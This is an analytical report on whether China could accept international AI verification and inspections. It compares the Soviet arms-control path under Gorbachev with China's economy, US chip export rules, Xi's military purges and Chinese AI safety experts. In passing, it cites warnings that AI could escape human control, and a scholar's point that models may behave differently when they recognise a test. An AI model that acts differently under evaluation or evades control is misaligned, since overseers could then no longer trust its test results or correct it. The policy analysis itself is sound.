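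The IMF expects China's growth to keep slowing because the workforce is shrinking, returns on investment are falling and productivity is growing more slowly. AI appeals to planners because it might do the work of missing workers and make the rest more productive. The state news agency Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reports an estimate by China's statisticians that "new growth drivers" provided more than 40% of growth in the first nine months of 2026. That category covers much more than AI, and the government has an interest in a high number because it has staked its reputation on new industries. Still, high-technology manufacturing grew by 14.3% while property shrank, so officials have good reason to look to technology for growth.

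Local governments have a similar incentive. Land sales to property developers used to provide much of their income, and many now need to attract other kinds of investment. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which some towns and counties are beating major cities to new projects. An agreement that limited the number of chips in these data centres would upset the officials who had just attracted the projects.

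However, AI Plus does not depend entirely on frontier AI. A factory can use an existing model to find faults in its products, and a hospital can use one to sort records. Beijing could therefore accept a limit on the largest training runs and still pursue most of the programme, if the limit were high enough. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would make this hard, because it would have banned a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Daley's scheme would interfere much less, because laboratories could carry on with the large runs they declared.

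Even mild limits would cause a problem, because the same data centres often train new models and run old ones. Inspectors checking the training would need access to machines that Chinese companies and public services relied on. By contrast, Soviet inspectors at the missile plant in Utah did not hold up any civilian industry. As China uses AI more widely, inspections could affect more of its economy.

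### Could the cost of the AI race change Beijing's mind?

The case that China is under Soviet-style pressure rests on its AI companies having fewer chips and less money than American ones. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital were holding back Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If frontier models keep getting more expensive, an agreement that capped both sides would spare China a race in which it is being outspent.

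AI takes up a far smaller share of China's output than defence did of the Soviet Union's, though. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of China's output. Ten companies spending at that rate would use less than 1%. Much of the money comes from companies that expect to earn it back from customers, whereas missiles in silos bring in no revenue. AI could still become a burden if the investments failed and banks or local governments had to cover the losses, and some in China already worry about overbuilding. But Beijing could respond by building fewer data centres, without inviting inspectors.

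Chips are a more serious constraint than money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is more optimistic. He told a conference in September that China had 21% of the world's computing capacity, against 46% for the United States, and would have 30% by 2030. The forecasts are not directly comparable, since Epoch AI counts one company's output, while Wu counts installed machines, including those with American chips and probably ordinary computers. China's expectations matter for inspections because a government that expected to catch up would see little reason to accept limits now, while one that expected to fall further behind might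 want them before the gap widened.

### What would relief from the chip rules be worth?

The newest US restrictions offer a way to estimate what Beijing might gain from a deal. Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips directly, so many have rented them in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule intended to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with Chinese parent companies.

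Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the low threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export law uses for chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates this to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model that analysts use as a standard unit. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

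Estimates of how much AI computing power China could lose vary. ChinaTalk calculates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's total, but a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters. In April it had put the share of the total at more than a third, so these numbers are quite uncertain. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated a 23% share for 2026 and forecast 32% for 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the rented computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

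If 2.8 million rented H100 equivalents are 32% of China's total, it would have about 8.8 million at the end of 2027, and about 6 million without renting. Lifting the rule could therefore give China as many as 2.8 million more, increasing its computing power by nearly half.

If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and providing the same computing power at home costs twice as much, replacing 2.8 million rented chips would cost China an extra $49 billion a year, about 0.2% of its output. That is too little to make it open secret laboratories to foreigners. But for now, China often can't buy replacements. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese chips perform 55–75% below the H100, and that AI companies must compete with phone and car makers for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer.

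Time is a better measure of the loss. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would add about six months to the American lead if Washington enforced it. A person familiar with Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, says the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both estimates amount to a delay of around half a year, though Lin's sources describe Moonshot as unusually dependent on foreign data centres.

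Beijing would have to discount that benefit for two reasons. First, the Commerce Department might not fully enforce the rule. If it stopped only half of the renting, lifting the rule would restore 1.4 million chips and save China perhaps three months. Second, Washington might bring the rule back. If Chinese leaders thought there was an even chance of that, the expected saving would fall to about six weeks. Both assumptions are illustrative. Inspections would be worthwhile for Beijing only if it believed that this saving outweighed all their drawbacks, including what foreigners learned about China's own chips.

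Pressure of this kind has worked on China before, in the audit-inspection deal of 2022, so Beijing might trade access for economic relief again. But it has easier ways to get relief from the chip rule. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. After the rule came out, Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its official account of the Shenzhen summit three days later called for cooperation on AI safety but did not mention chip controls. So far, China has treated chips as a trade dispute and has not publicly linked them to any form of verification.

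Washington could also offer relief without asking to inspect anything in China. Under the rule, officials decide on licences case by case, with no stated criteria. They could allow a data centre in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers on condition that American inspectors visited it and checked the size of the training runs. This would give inspectors access to some of China's most advanced AI work, but on Malaysian territory and with the consent of the data centre's owner. Beijing would not have accepted the principle of inspection, and laboratories in China would stay closed to inspectors.

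Beijing may not want all the relief that Washington could offer. In 2025, after the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling China a weakened chip called the H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. According to Garcia Herrero, American chips help Chinese companies keep up now, but relying on them delays the move to domestic ones. Analysts quoted by Lin expect Huawei to fill part of the gap by 2027, but they expect China to fall further behind the leading American models first.

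A larger offer could change the calculation. If Washington also relaxed its controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment, it would remove the limits that Epoch AI expects to hold Huawei back for years, and the benefit to China would last longer than any rental contract. But it would be hard for an AI agreement to offer China chips in return, because inspectors would count chips and a strict agreement would limit them. Moscow gave up missiles in exchange for the removal of a different set of missiles from West Germany. Under a cap on training, Beijing could use the extra computing power for AI Plus but not for catching up with American frontier models, which would be the most valuable use of it.

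## Could a change of leaders in Beijing bring a change of policy?

A new leader could make inspections possible in China, but one is unlikely to take office before the early 2030s and might be no more willing than Xi Jinping. Most analysts expect Xi to begin a fourth term at the Communist Party's congress in the second half of 2027, and he has named no successor. Xi probably already has the power to overrule his generals on inspections, so China could accept them under him if he wanted it to.

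### How deaths and dismissals changed the Soviet leadership

The Soviet Union changed leaders twice in the 1980s without any movement on inspections before Gorbachev took over. Brezhnev died in November 1982, aged 75. Andropov then led for fifteen months and Konstantin Chernenko for thirteen, and both died in office. The day after Chernenko's death in March 1985, the party chose Gorbachev, who at 54 was the youngest full member of the Politburo.

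The death of Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, in December 1984 mattered almost as much. He had managed arms production since 1941 and held a full vote in the Politburo. His successor, Sergei Sokolov, received only a non-voting seat, so the armed forces had no vote of their own when Marshal Akhromeyev argued against inspection in June 1986.

Gorbachev removed other potential opponents himself. In July 1985 he moved Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years, to the largely ceremonial post of head of state. Gromyko kept his Politburo vote, but Shevardnadze took over the ministry, which drafted instructions for Soviet negotiators. That month Grigory Romanov, who supervised the arms industry for the party, lost his Politburo seat. By February 1986, three of the ten full members in place when Gorbachev took over were gone.

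Gorbachev did not remove everyone who might object to inspections. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, became a full voting member of the Politburo in April 1985, and the KGB was still resisting inspections a year later. Turnover gave Gorbachev a more favourable Politburo, but he still had to use that support to change policy.

Mathias Rust's landing in Moscow in May 1987 let Gorbachev change the military command too. Within two days he had replaced Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, whom he promoted over more senior officers. Yazov owed his job to Gorbachev and was less likely than Sokolov to resist the INF Treaty.

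### Xi's fourth term and the missing successor

Xi is 73, the age at which Chernenko died. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi also holds the more powerful post of party general secretary, which had no fixed limit, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022. The party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and called the next party congress for the second half of 2027. Before the meeting, analysts speculated that Xi might take Mao Zedong's title of party chairman, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese Communist Party's fifth plenum*. He is still general secretary in Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

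Xi has a good reason not to name an heir. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports that three researchers at the Asia Society, an American institute, think choosing one would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully control. In the same article, a China specialist mentions Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier, as a figure to watch, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him.

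The clearest signal of a coming change of leader would be the appointment of a civilian vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the armed forces. Xi received that post in 2010, two years before he became leader. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection from the Washington research institute CSIS, Brian Hart writes that he would be surprised to see such an appointment soon, because he expects Xi to lead the party until at least 2032.

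The congress could still replace most of the people around him. By an informal rule, leaders aged 68 or over retire when a congress meets. If Xi applied it to everyone but himself, he and Ding would be the only two of the seven Politburo Standing Committee members to stay. But he ignored the rule in 2022 by keeping himself and General Zhang Youxia in office.

Younger officials are already moving up in the provinces. In *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, Deng finds that officials born between 1964 and 1969 increasingly hold the top provincial party posts, while those born in the 1970s are becoming governors. The acting mayor of Shanghai, appointed in September, was born in 1972. Deng thinks a recognised successor is unlikely to emerge before the congress.

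These officials started their careers when China was opening to foreign trade, which might make them more comfortable with outsiders. But they also watched their country grow stronger, while Gorbachev's generation had watched the Soviet Union fall behind. Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, describes the rising generation of Chinese military officers as more confident than their elders and used to hearing that America is in decline. Confident leaders may fear inspectors less, but they also have less reason to make concessions.

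Xi might leave office without planning to. According to US life tables, a man of 73 has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying within five years, though Xi's medical care probably makes his risk lower. If he died without an heir, his successor might need years to gain control. Mao died in September 1976, and by the end of 1978 his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had lost the leading role to Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy.

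A planned handover could produce a weaker leader than Gorbachev. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko were all dead when he took over, so no former leader could rally opponents against him. Hart points out that Jiang Zemin, who led China until 2002, kept control of the military commission for two more years and undermined his successor, Hu Jintao. If Xi did the same, a new general secretary would need his approval, or at least his silence, before opening laboratories to Americans.

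### The removals in China's military command

Xi appointed six generals to the CMC in 2022, and five have since lost their posts.

| General | Post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Dismissed in 2023 and expelled from the party in 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expelled in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
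| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Promoted to vice-chairman in October 2025 and to the Politburo in October 2026 |

On 24 January the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation (Jiang 2026, *Senior military officials under investigation*). The Politburo expelled them on 21 September. Investigators found that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). At its October meeting the Central Committee endorsed the expulsion of 33 people (Loo 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). Only 279 members and alternates attended, the lowest turnout in decades.

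The removals go far below the commission. A CSIS database shows that of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later, 41 had been purged or possibly purged by 20 February 2026. Some cases are listed only as possible because many of these officers have vanished from public view. Across the senior command, Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution count at least 36 official removals, and as many as 101 if every disappearance is included.

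### Has Xi removed a military veto?

Xi may have removed the people best placed to stop him. Akhromeyev could argue with Gorbachev in front of the Politburo because he had the respect of the armed forces. Zhang Youxia had comparable standing as a combat veteran, and Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology believes he used it. Fravel told the American broadcaster NPR that the removals suggested that the generals "have been defying Xi" (*China's top generals under investigation as country's leader clears out ranks*, Fadel, Fravel and Ruwitch, 2026). The one general left on the commission made his career in discipline and personnel work, not in commanding troops.

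Wuthnow warns that the next generals may be too weak to object if Xi becomes overconfident about a war over Taiwan. The same weakness would make it harder for them to object to inspections.

There is no public evidence that Zhang or his colleagues blocked an agreement on AI, or that anyone proposed one they could have blocked. The official charges concern loyalty and bribery. The army's newspaper also accused Zhang and Liu of doing "tremendous damage" to combat capability, according to China Daily (2026). Xi seems to want armed forces that obey him and can fight, whereas Gorbachev removed officers who stood in the way of a treaty. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, thinks the purge had very little to do with relations with the United States.

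There is better evidence for the other reading, that the purge makes officials more cautious. Loo quotes the political scientist Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, who says officials now face punishment for both mistakes and inaction, so they concentrate on visible displays of compliance. Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society says the discipline drive makes "any misstep personally ruinous". Party investigators punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, including 105 of provincial or ministerial rank and above.

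Zhang's accusers also claimed that he had passed nuclear secrets to the CIA. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks the claim is probably false and politically useful, and the official announcement of Zhang's expulsion does not mention it. Officers will still have noticed it, and one who suggested letting American inspectors into a data centre that the military used would risk a similar accusation.

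Diplomats are not much better protected. The 33 people expelled include Liu Jianchao, who ran the party's relations with foreign political parties. Many observers had expected him to become foreign minister. Qin Gang lost that job in 2023 after seven months. Neither man is known to have been removed for being open to foreigners, but both held the sort of position from which Shevardnadze and Oleg Grinevsky helped Gorbachev.

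The two readings are compatible. The purge has probably made it easier for Xi to impose a decision on the armed forces, but it has probably also made it harder for anyone to suggest one to him. Few officials in Beijing would risk making such a suggestion, as Grinevsky did, so the first move would almost certainly have to come from Xi. He might also hear little that could change his mind, since Christensen expects newly promoted officers to pass him only good news.

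Fear among officials would also make an agreement harder to comply with. Inspectors compare what a country declares with what they find, so Beijing would need accurate figures from companies and local governments. In a speech published in October, Xi complained that officials ignored some of his directives or carried them out wrongly while professing loyalty. A local leader who under-reported the chips in a data centre could put China in breach of a treaty without Beijing's knowledge.

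### Could Xi reverse course himself?

Xi has abandoned a major policy while staying in power. From 2020 his government tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. On 16 October 2022 he told the party congress that China had pursued this zero-Covid policy without wavering. The government relaxed some rules on 11 November. Later that month, after a deadly fire in the locked-down city of Urumqi, protesters gathered in several cities, and some called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government ended most of the remaining controls.

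This shows that Xi can quickly drop a policy closely tied to his own name. He had just secured a third term and filled the Standing Committee with allies, so no rival could easily use the reversal against him. If power makes a leader more flexible, Xi may be better placed to change course than a new leader who still has to prove himself.

However, much of the bureaucracy had reason to welcome the end of zero-Covid. The policy was already failing because the Omicron variant spread faster than officials could trace it. Lockdowns hurt companies and families, and local governments were running out of money for testing. But few Chinese officials would gain directly from admitting foreign inspectors, and the security services would have the most to lose.

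Xi also needed nobody else's agreement to end zero-Covid. He could change the rules overnight and restore them if he had to. An inspection agreement would require American consent, and China could not take back what inspectors had already learned. Xi did not have to admit a mistake either. In February 2023 the leadership declared a "decisive victory" over the epidemic, although outside estimates put the deaths that followed the reopening at well over a million. Ending lockdowns did not require openness, and the World Health Organization complained that China was under-reporting deaths. The episode is good evidence that Xi can reverse a domestic policy, but weak evidence that he would accept foreign inspections.

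Mao's opening to the United States is a closer parallel in that it involved a rival. He received President Richard Nixon in Beijing in February 1972, at the age of 78, after more than two decades of hostility. He had no serious rival at home, and he changed course because border clashes in 1969 had convinced him that the Soviet Union was the greater danger. He had already agreed to the visit when his defence minister and chosen heir, Lin Biao, died while fleeing the country in September 1971. Xi might also change course if he came to fear uncontrolled AI more than American spying. Mao, however, did not have to open any secret site to Nixon.

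### How well can outsiders judge a successor?

Observers have often been wrong about what new leaders in closed systems would do. Gromyko recommended Gorbachev to the party and lost his post as foreign minister less than four months later. In June 1985 Reagan wrote in his diary that he was too cynical to believe Gorbachev was a different type of Soviet leader. But the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown had identified Gorbachev as a likely reformer several years earlier, and British prime minister Margaret Thatcher said in December 1984 that she could do business with him.

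Many observers made the opposite mistake with Xi. His father had helped to open southern China to foreign investment, which encouraged hopes that Xi would be a reformer too. In January 2013 Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist, predicted that Xi would revive economic reform, probably ease political controls, and release the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, who died in custody in 2017.

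These mistakes happen because officials in such systems rise by agreeing with their superiors, so their public records are a poor guide to what they would do once nobody outranked them. Xi's likely successors have a stronger reason than most to hide any doubts about secrecy, because he has expelled even close allies for disloyalty.

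## Do China's AI experts have the influence that Gorbachev's advisers had?

China's AI safety experts appear to have less influence than Gorbachev's advisers had. In 1986 a Soviet physicist persuaded Gorbachev to let Americans install monitoring equipment around a nuclear test site. Several Chinese experts hold advisory posts, warn publicly that AI could escape human control, and write about how rival countries might check each other's models. But as far as outsiders can tell, none of them works closely with Xi Jinping, and none has persuaded him to let foreigners monitor a Chinese laboratory.

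### How Soviet advisers reached the leader

Gorbachev's advisers Yakovlev and Chernyaev were both party officials. Yakovlev had been ambassador to Canada for ten years and got to know Gorbachev during Gorbachev's visit there in 1983. Gorbachev put him in charge of party propaganda in 1985 and made him a full member of the Politburo in 1987. Chernyaev became Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide in February 1986. He drafted letters and speeches and took notes at Politburo meetings, so he could give Gorbachev his own view after the generals had given theirs.

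Georgi Arbatov ran an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that studied the United States and Canada. Its researchers could read Western publications and meet Americans, which few Soviet citizens could do. Arbatov also belonged to the Palme Commission, an international group of politicians and experts that argued in 1982 that rivals could be secure only if they cooperated. Gorbachev later adopted the same idea in his New Thinking.

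The best-connected scientists were Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, and Roald Sagdeev, who ran its Space Research Institute. Sagdeev recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Andropov brought Velikhov into working groups that advised the Politburo, so the leadership already knew him when Gorbachev took over. Velikhov was also an unofficial channel between Moscow and Washington. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked with both men, recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) that they sought American partners because any Soviet initiative would also have to work in Washington.

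### American seismologists near Semipalatinsk, 1986

Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, saying that nobody could verify a ban. Seismometers close to a test site can detect underground blasts that distant stations would miss. By the spring of 1986 Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing, and Velikhov wanted to show that verification was possible.

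The plan he adopted came from Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran describes drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev in January 1986, asking each to let private scientists set up seismic stations around his country's test site. A Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters also urge Reagan to stop testing, which ended that approach. Cochran then met Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director of Arbatov's institute, at a conference in Virginia, and Kokoshin liked the idea. Soon afterwards von Hippel visited Velikhov in Moscow, and Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop there.

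Cochran presented the proposal at the workshop on 22 May. Velikhov had just come back from Chernobyl, where he had advised on stopping the release of radioactivity and received a large dose, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). On 28 May he signed an agreement for the Academy with the NRDC's chairman. Velikhov asked the Americans to come within about a month, long before Soviet scientists could expect to visit Nevada.

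Velikhov needed the consent of much of the Soviet security establishment. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he said he had spoken to Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeyev beforehand and "had permission". Written approval took longer. On 25 June six senior officials signed a memorandum on the project, including Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Sokolov, Filipp Bobkov of the KGB, and Yefim Slavsky, whose ministry built nuclear weapons. The party's Central Committee accepted their reasoning on 9 July in its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986). The American seismologists had already been in the country for five days, and they set up their first station that same day.

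The military strongly opposed the project, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman 2010). To satisfy the military, Velikhov and Cochran agreed to turn the instruments off if Soviet testing resumed. The seismologists would also work about 200 kilometres from the test site, and Soviet officers could shut the stations down. These limits help explain why the defence minister could sign the memorandum a day before Akhromeyev argued against army inspections in the Politburo.

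*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and, by the end of August, had set up three stations around the site, which American and Soviet scientists ran together. It also reports that the early recordings fitted the assumptions behind an American calculation that about 25 such stations in the Soviet Union and 15 elsewhere could monitor a ban on all but small explosions.

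The recordings were also relevant to an American accusation that Moscow had broken an earlier limit of 150 kilotons per test. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its seismic waves. The rock deep below the Soviet site weakens these waves less than the rock below Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger from a distance than an American test of the same size. Cochran said the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance. He had negotiated the project and wanted a test ban, so he had reason to present the results favorably.

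The stations never had to detect cheating. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, an officer flew to each station before every test and sealed the instruments. At first the stations were out of action about half the time, because the Americans had trouble getting back to switch them back on. But Moscow had to warn the NRDC before each test, and it had never announced its tests before.

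The Reagan administration obstructed the other half of the bargain. It told visiting Soviet seismologists that they could not see the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. Moscow refused, and the visitors had to leave after seven days. While in California, they chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. In this case, Soviet officials were more willing than American ones to admit foreign scientists.

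The agreement gave Gorbachev a working example of foreign monitoring six weeks before Grinevsky accepted inspections in Stockholm. It was not itself a turn toward accepting inspections, because Moscow could have ended it at any time. It was also useful propaganda. In the July resolution, the Central Committee told its propaganda department to promote the project through a television report and an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda*.

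Velikhov did not always get his way. In February 1987 he proposed inviting foreign scientists and journalists to Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test range where the Pentagon claimed that Soviet lasers could attack satellites. Akhromeyev objected, as did the head of the KGB and the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry. According to the CPSU Central Committee's *Resolution of the CC CPSU* (1987), they warned that the lasers were so outdated that visitors would suspect a trick, and that visitors would also see secret air-defence equipment nearby. The Central Committee rejected Velikhov's proposal. He took American politicians to a disputed radar station in September 1987, and American scientists, including von Hippel, to Sary Shagan in 1989. Von Hippel found the lasers "really pitiful".

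### The experts behind China's AI safety association

China's closest equivalent to Velikhov's circle is a group of scientists and former officials who have warned about advanced AI since the late 2010s. Their main achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched in Paris in February 2025. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test AI models in November 2023, and some Chinese scientists wanted China to have one too. Andrew Yao, China's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for one in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*

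That month the party's Central Committee included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and the government avoided choosing between them by backing a network that included most of the main contenders. The experts have some influence, since they took an idea from abroad and got official support for it in little more than a year.

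They did not get an institute that can inspect or test anything. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff or budget at the association, and its website was only in English. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat and suggests that the government had not yet decided how to approach AI safety. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name.

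The members' personal connections matter more than the association itself. The table lists the main figures and two organisations that work on the same questions.

| Person or organisation | Position | Route to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua University, winner of the Turing Award | Xi praised his work in a public letter in 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance | Advises the State Council; chaired a science-ministry committee that published AI ethics norms in 2021 |
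| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sits on a national AI governance committee; directs Beijing's city-level safety institute |
| Zhou Bowen | Heads Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-backed laboratory that tests frontier models |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Tsinghua research centre under Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister | Fu's links to the foreign ministry; long-running talks with American think tanks |
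| Concordia AI | Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety | Indirect, mainly through partners such as Shanghai AI Laboratory |

These positions give the experts several ways to be heard. Xue can advise the cabinet, and Zhou's researchers can show officials what a dangerous model does. In 2025, Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with test results. None of these routes is as direct as Chernyaev's was, and only Xue's leads to the centre of government.

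Xi and the rest of the Politburo also hear from scientists at study sessions, two of which have been on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first, in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. Neither is among the four people whom Singer and colleagues profile as builders of the association. The official summary of the 2025 session did warn of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and call for systems of monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety group may be influencing the leadership, but they describe the group's view as a minority position in a policy world concerned mainly with growth.

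Chinese companies' conduct gives some support to the sceptics. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was missing when companies renewed the commitments in 2025. None of the Chinese firms that signed the international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Beijing has judged the safety of models mainly by whether they threaten the party's rule. Officials who think that way may listen closely to Zeng or Yao about losing control of AI and still see no reason to accept American inspections.

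### What Chinese scholars say about verification

Dong, a fellow at CISS, comes closest to making a case for verification. Dong argues that governments are wrong to wait for trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control worked without it, through seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. Dong also sees limits to the comparison, since AI models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. A single certificate would therefore be worth little, and checks would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

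Dong's proposals would keep foreigners away from most secrets. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, and developers would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. Chinese, American and other scientists would decide together what to test and what evidence to require. Dong does not propose sending inspectors into Chinese data centres. The proposals still go beyond promises of good conduct, because Dong accepts that Washington has little reason to believe a Chinese pledge that outsiders cannot check.

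Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, sets firmer limits. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) supports exchanging test methods, reporting incidents and agreeing on common terms for risks. She rejects any arrangement in which one country writes the standards and the other submits to inspection, and says China cannot treat one country's test results as international standards. She also opposes using safety tests as a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering details.

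Reciprocal inspections would meet Cai's first objection. Her objection to audits is harder to meet. Inspectors could still count chips or limit the connections between them, but they could not check training records closely.

Other researchers at her university apply the same reasoning to chips. American rules issued in January 2026 require advanced chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants argue that accepting these tests could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. They also report Chinese fears that the Americans might tamper with the chips or install backdoors. Soviet officials had similar worries about Western aircraft in 1986, and the negotiators found a compromise.

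In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), the deputy director of CISS, suggests starting with emergency contacts, incident reports and a joint technical working group on testing, but does not discuss inspections. She thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical. She also mildly criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for its dialogue with Washington and for letting the Americans shape much of it.

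China's approach to AI safety might also create resistance to outside checks. Zhu, a Chinese expert, told The Star (*Strengthened China-US AI ties stressed*, 2026) that Americans favour external oversight, while China prefers to build safeguards into AI from the start. He considers both approaches valid. But built-in safeguards reassure a rival only if it can confirm that they are there.

These scholars accept that the two countries must be able to check something, but disagree about how much. Hopeful foreigners sometimes read more than this into Chinese statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites warnings from Yao, Zeng and Xue, along with official speeches, as evidence that China wants to coordinate. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it has an interest in finding such evidence. None of the statements the paper quotes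 mentions inspection.

### How far do they resemble Gorbachev's advisers?

The Chinese experts most resemble Velikhov and Arbatov in their foreign contacts. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings, and Zeng advised on an international scientific report on AI risks. CISS explains Americans to Chinese officials and Chinese positions to Americans, much as Arbatov's institute did for the Soviet Union.

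These contacts are getting harder to keep up. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and may fear that taking part will cause them travel or regulatory problems. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its trade blacklist. In 1986 the NRDC got an export licence for its seismic equipment in little more than a week. An American group that wanted to install monitoring devices in a Chinese data centre would probably wait much longer, even if Beijing had invited it.

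Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Chinese essays on verification are personal views or sanctioned messages. Cai's article appeared in the state-owned *China Daily* on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, so it probably stayed within limits that officials accepted. Concordia AI collected commentary on the visit in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and warns that such views are not official policy but help to shape the debate. A sanctioned message can be sincere, as Velikhov's interview in *Pravda* shows, but it is weaker evidence of influence, because officials may be using the scholar to speak to Washington without taking the scholar's advice.

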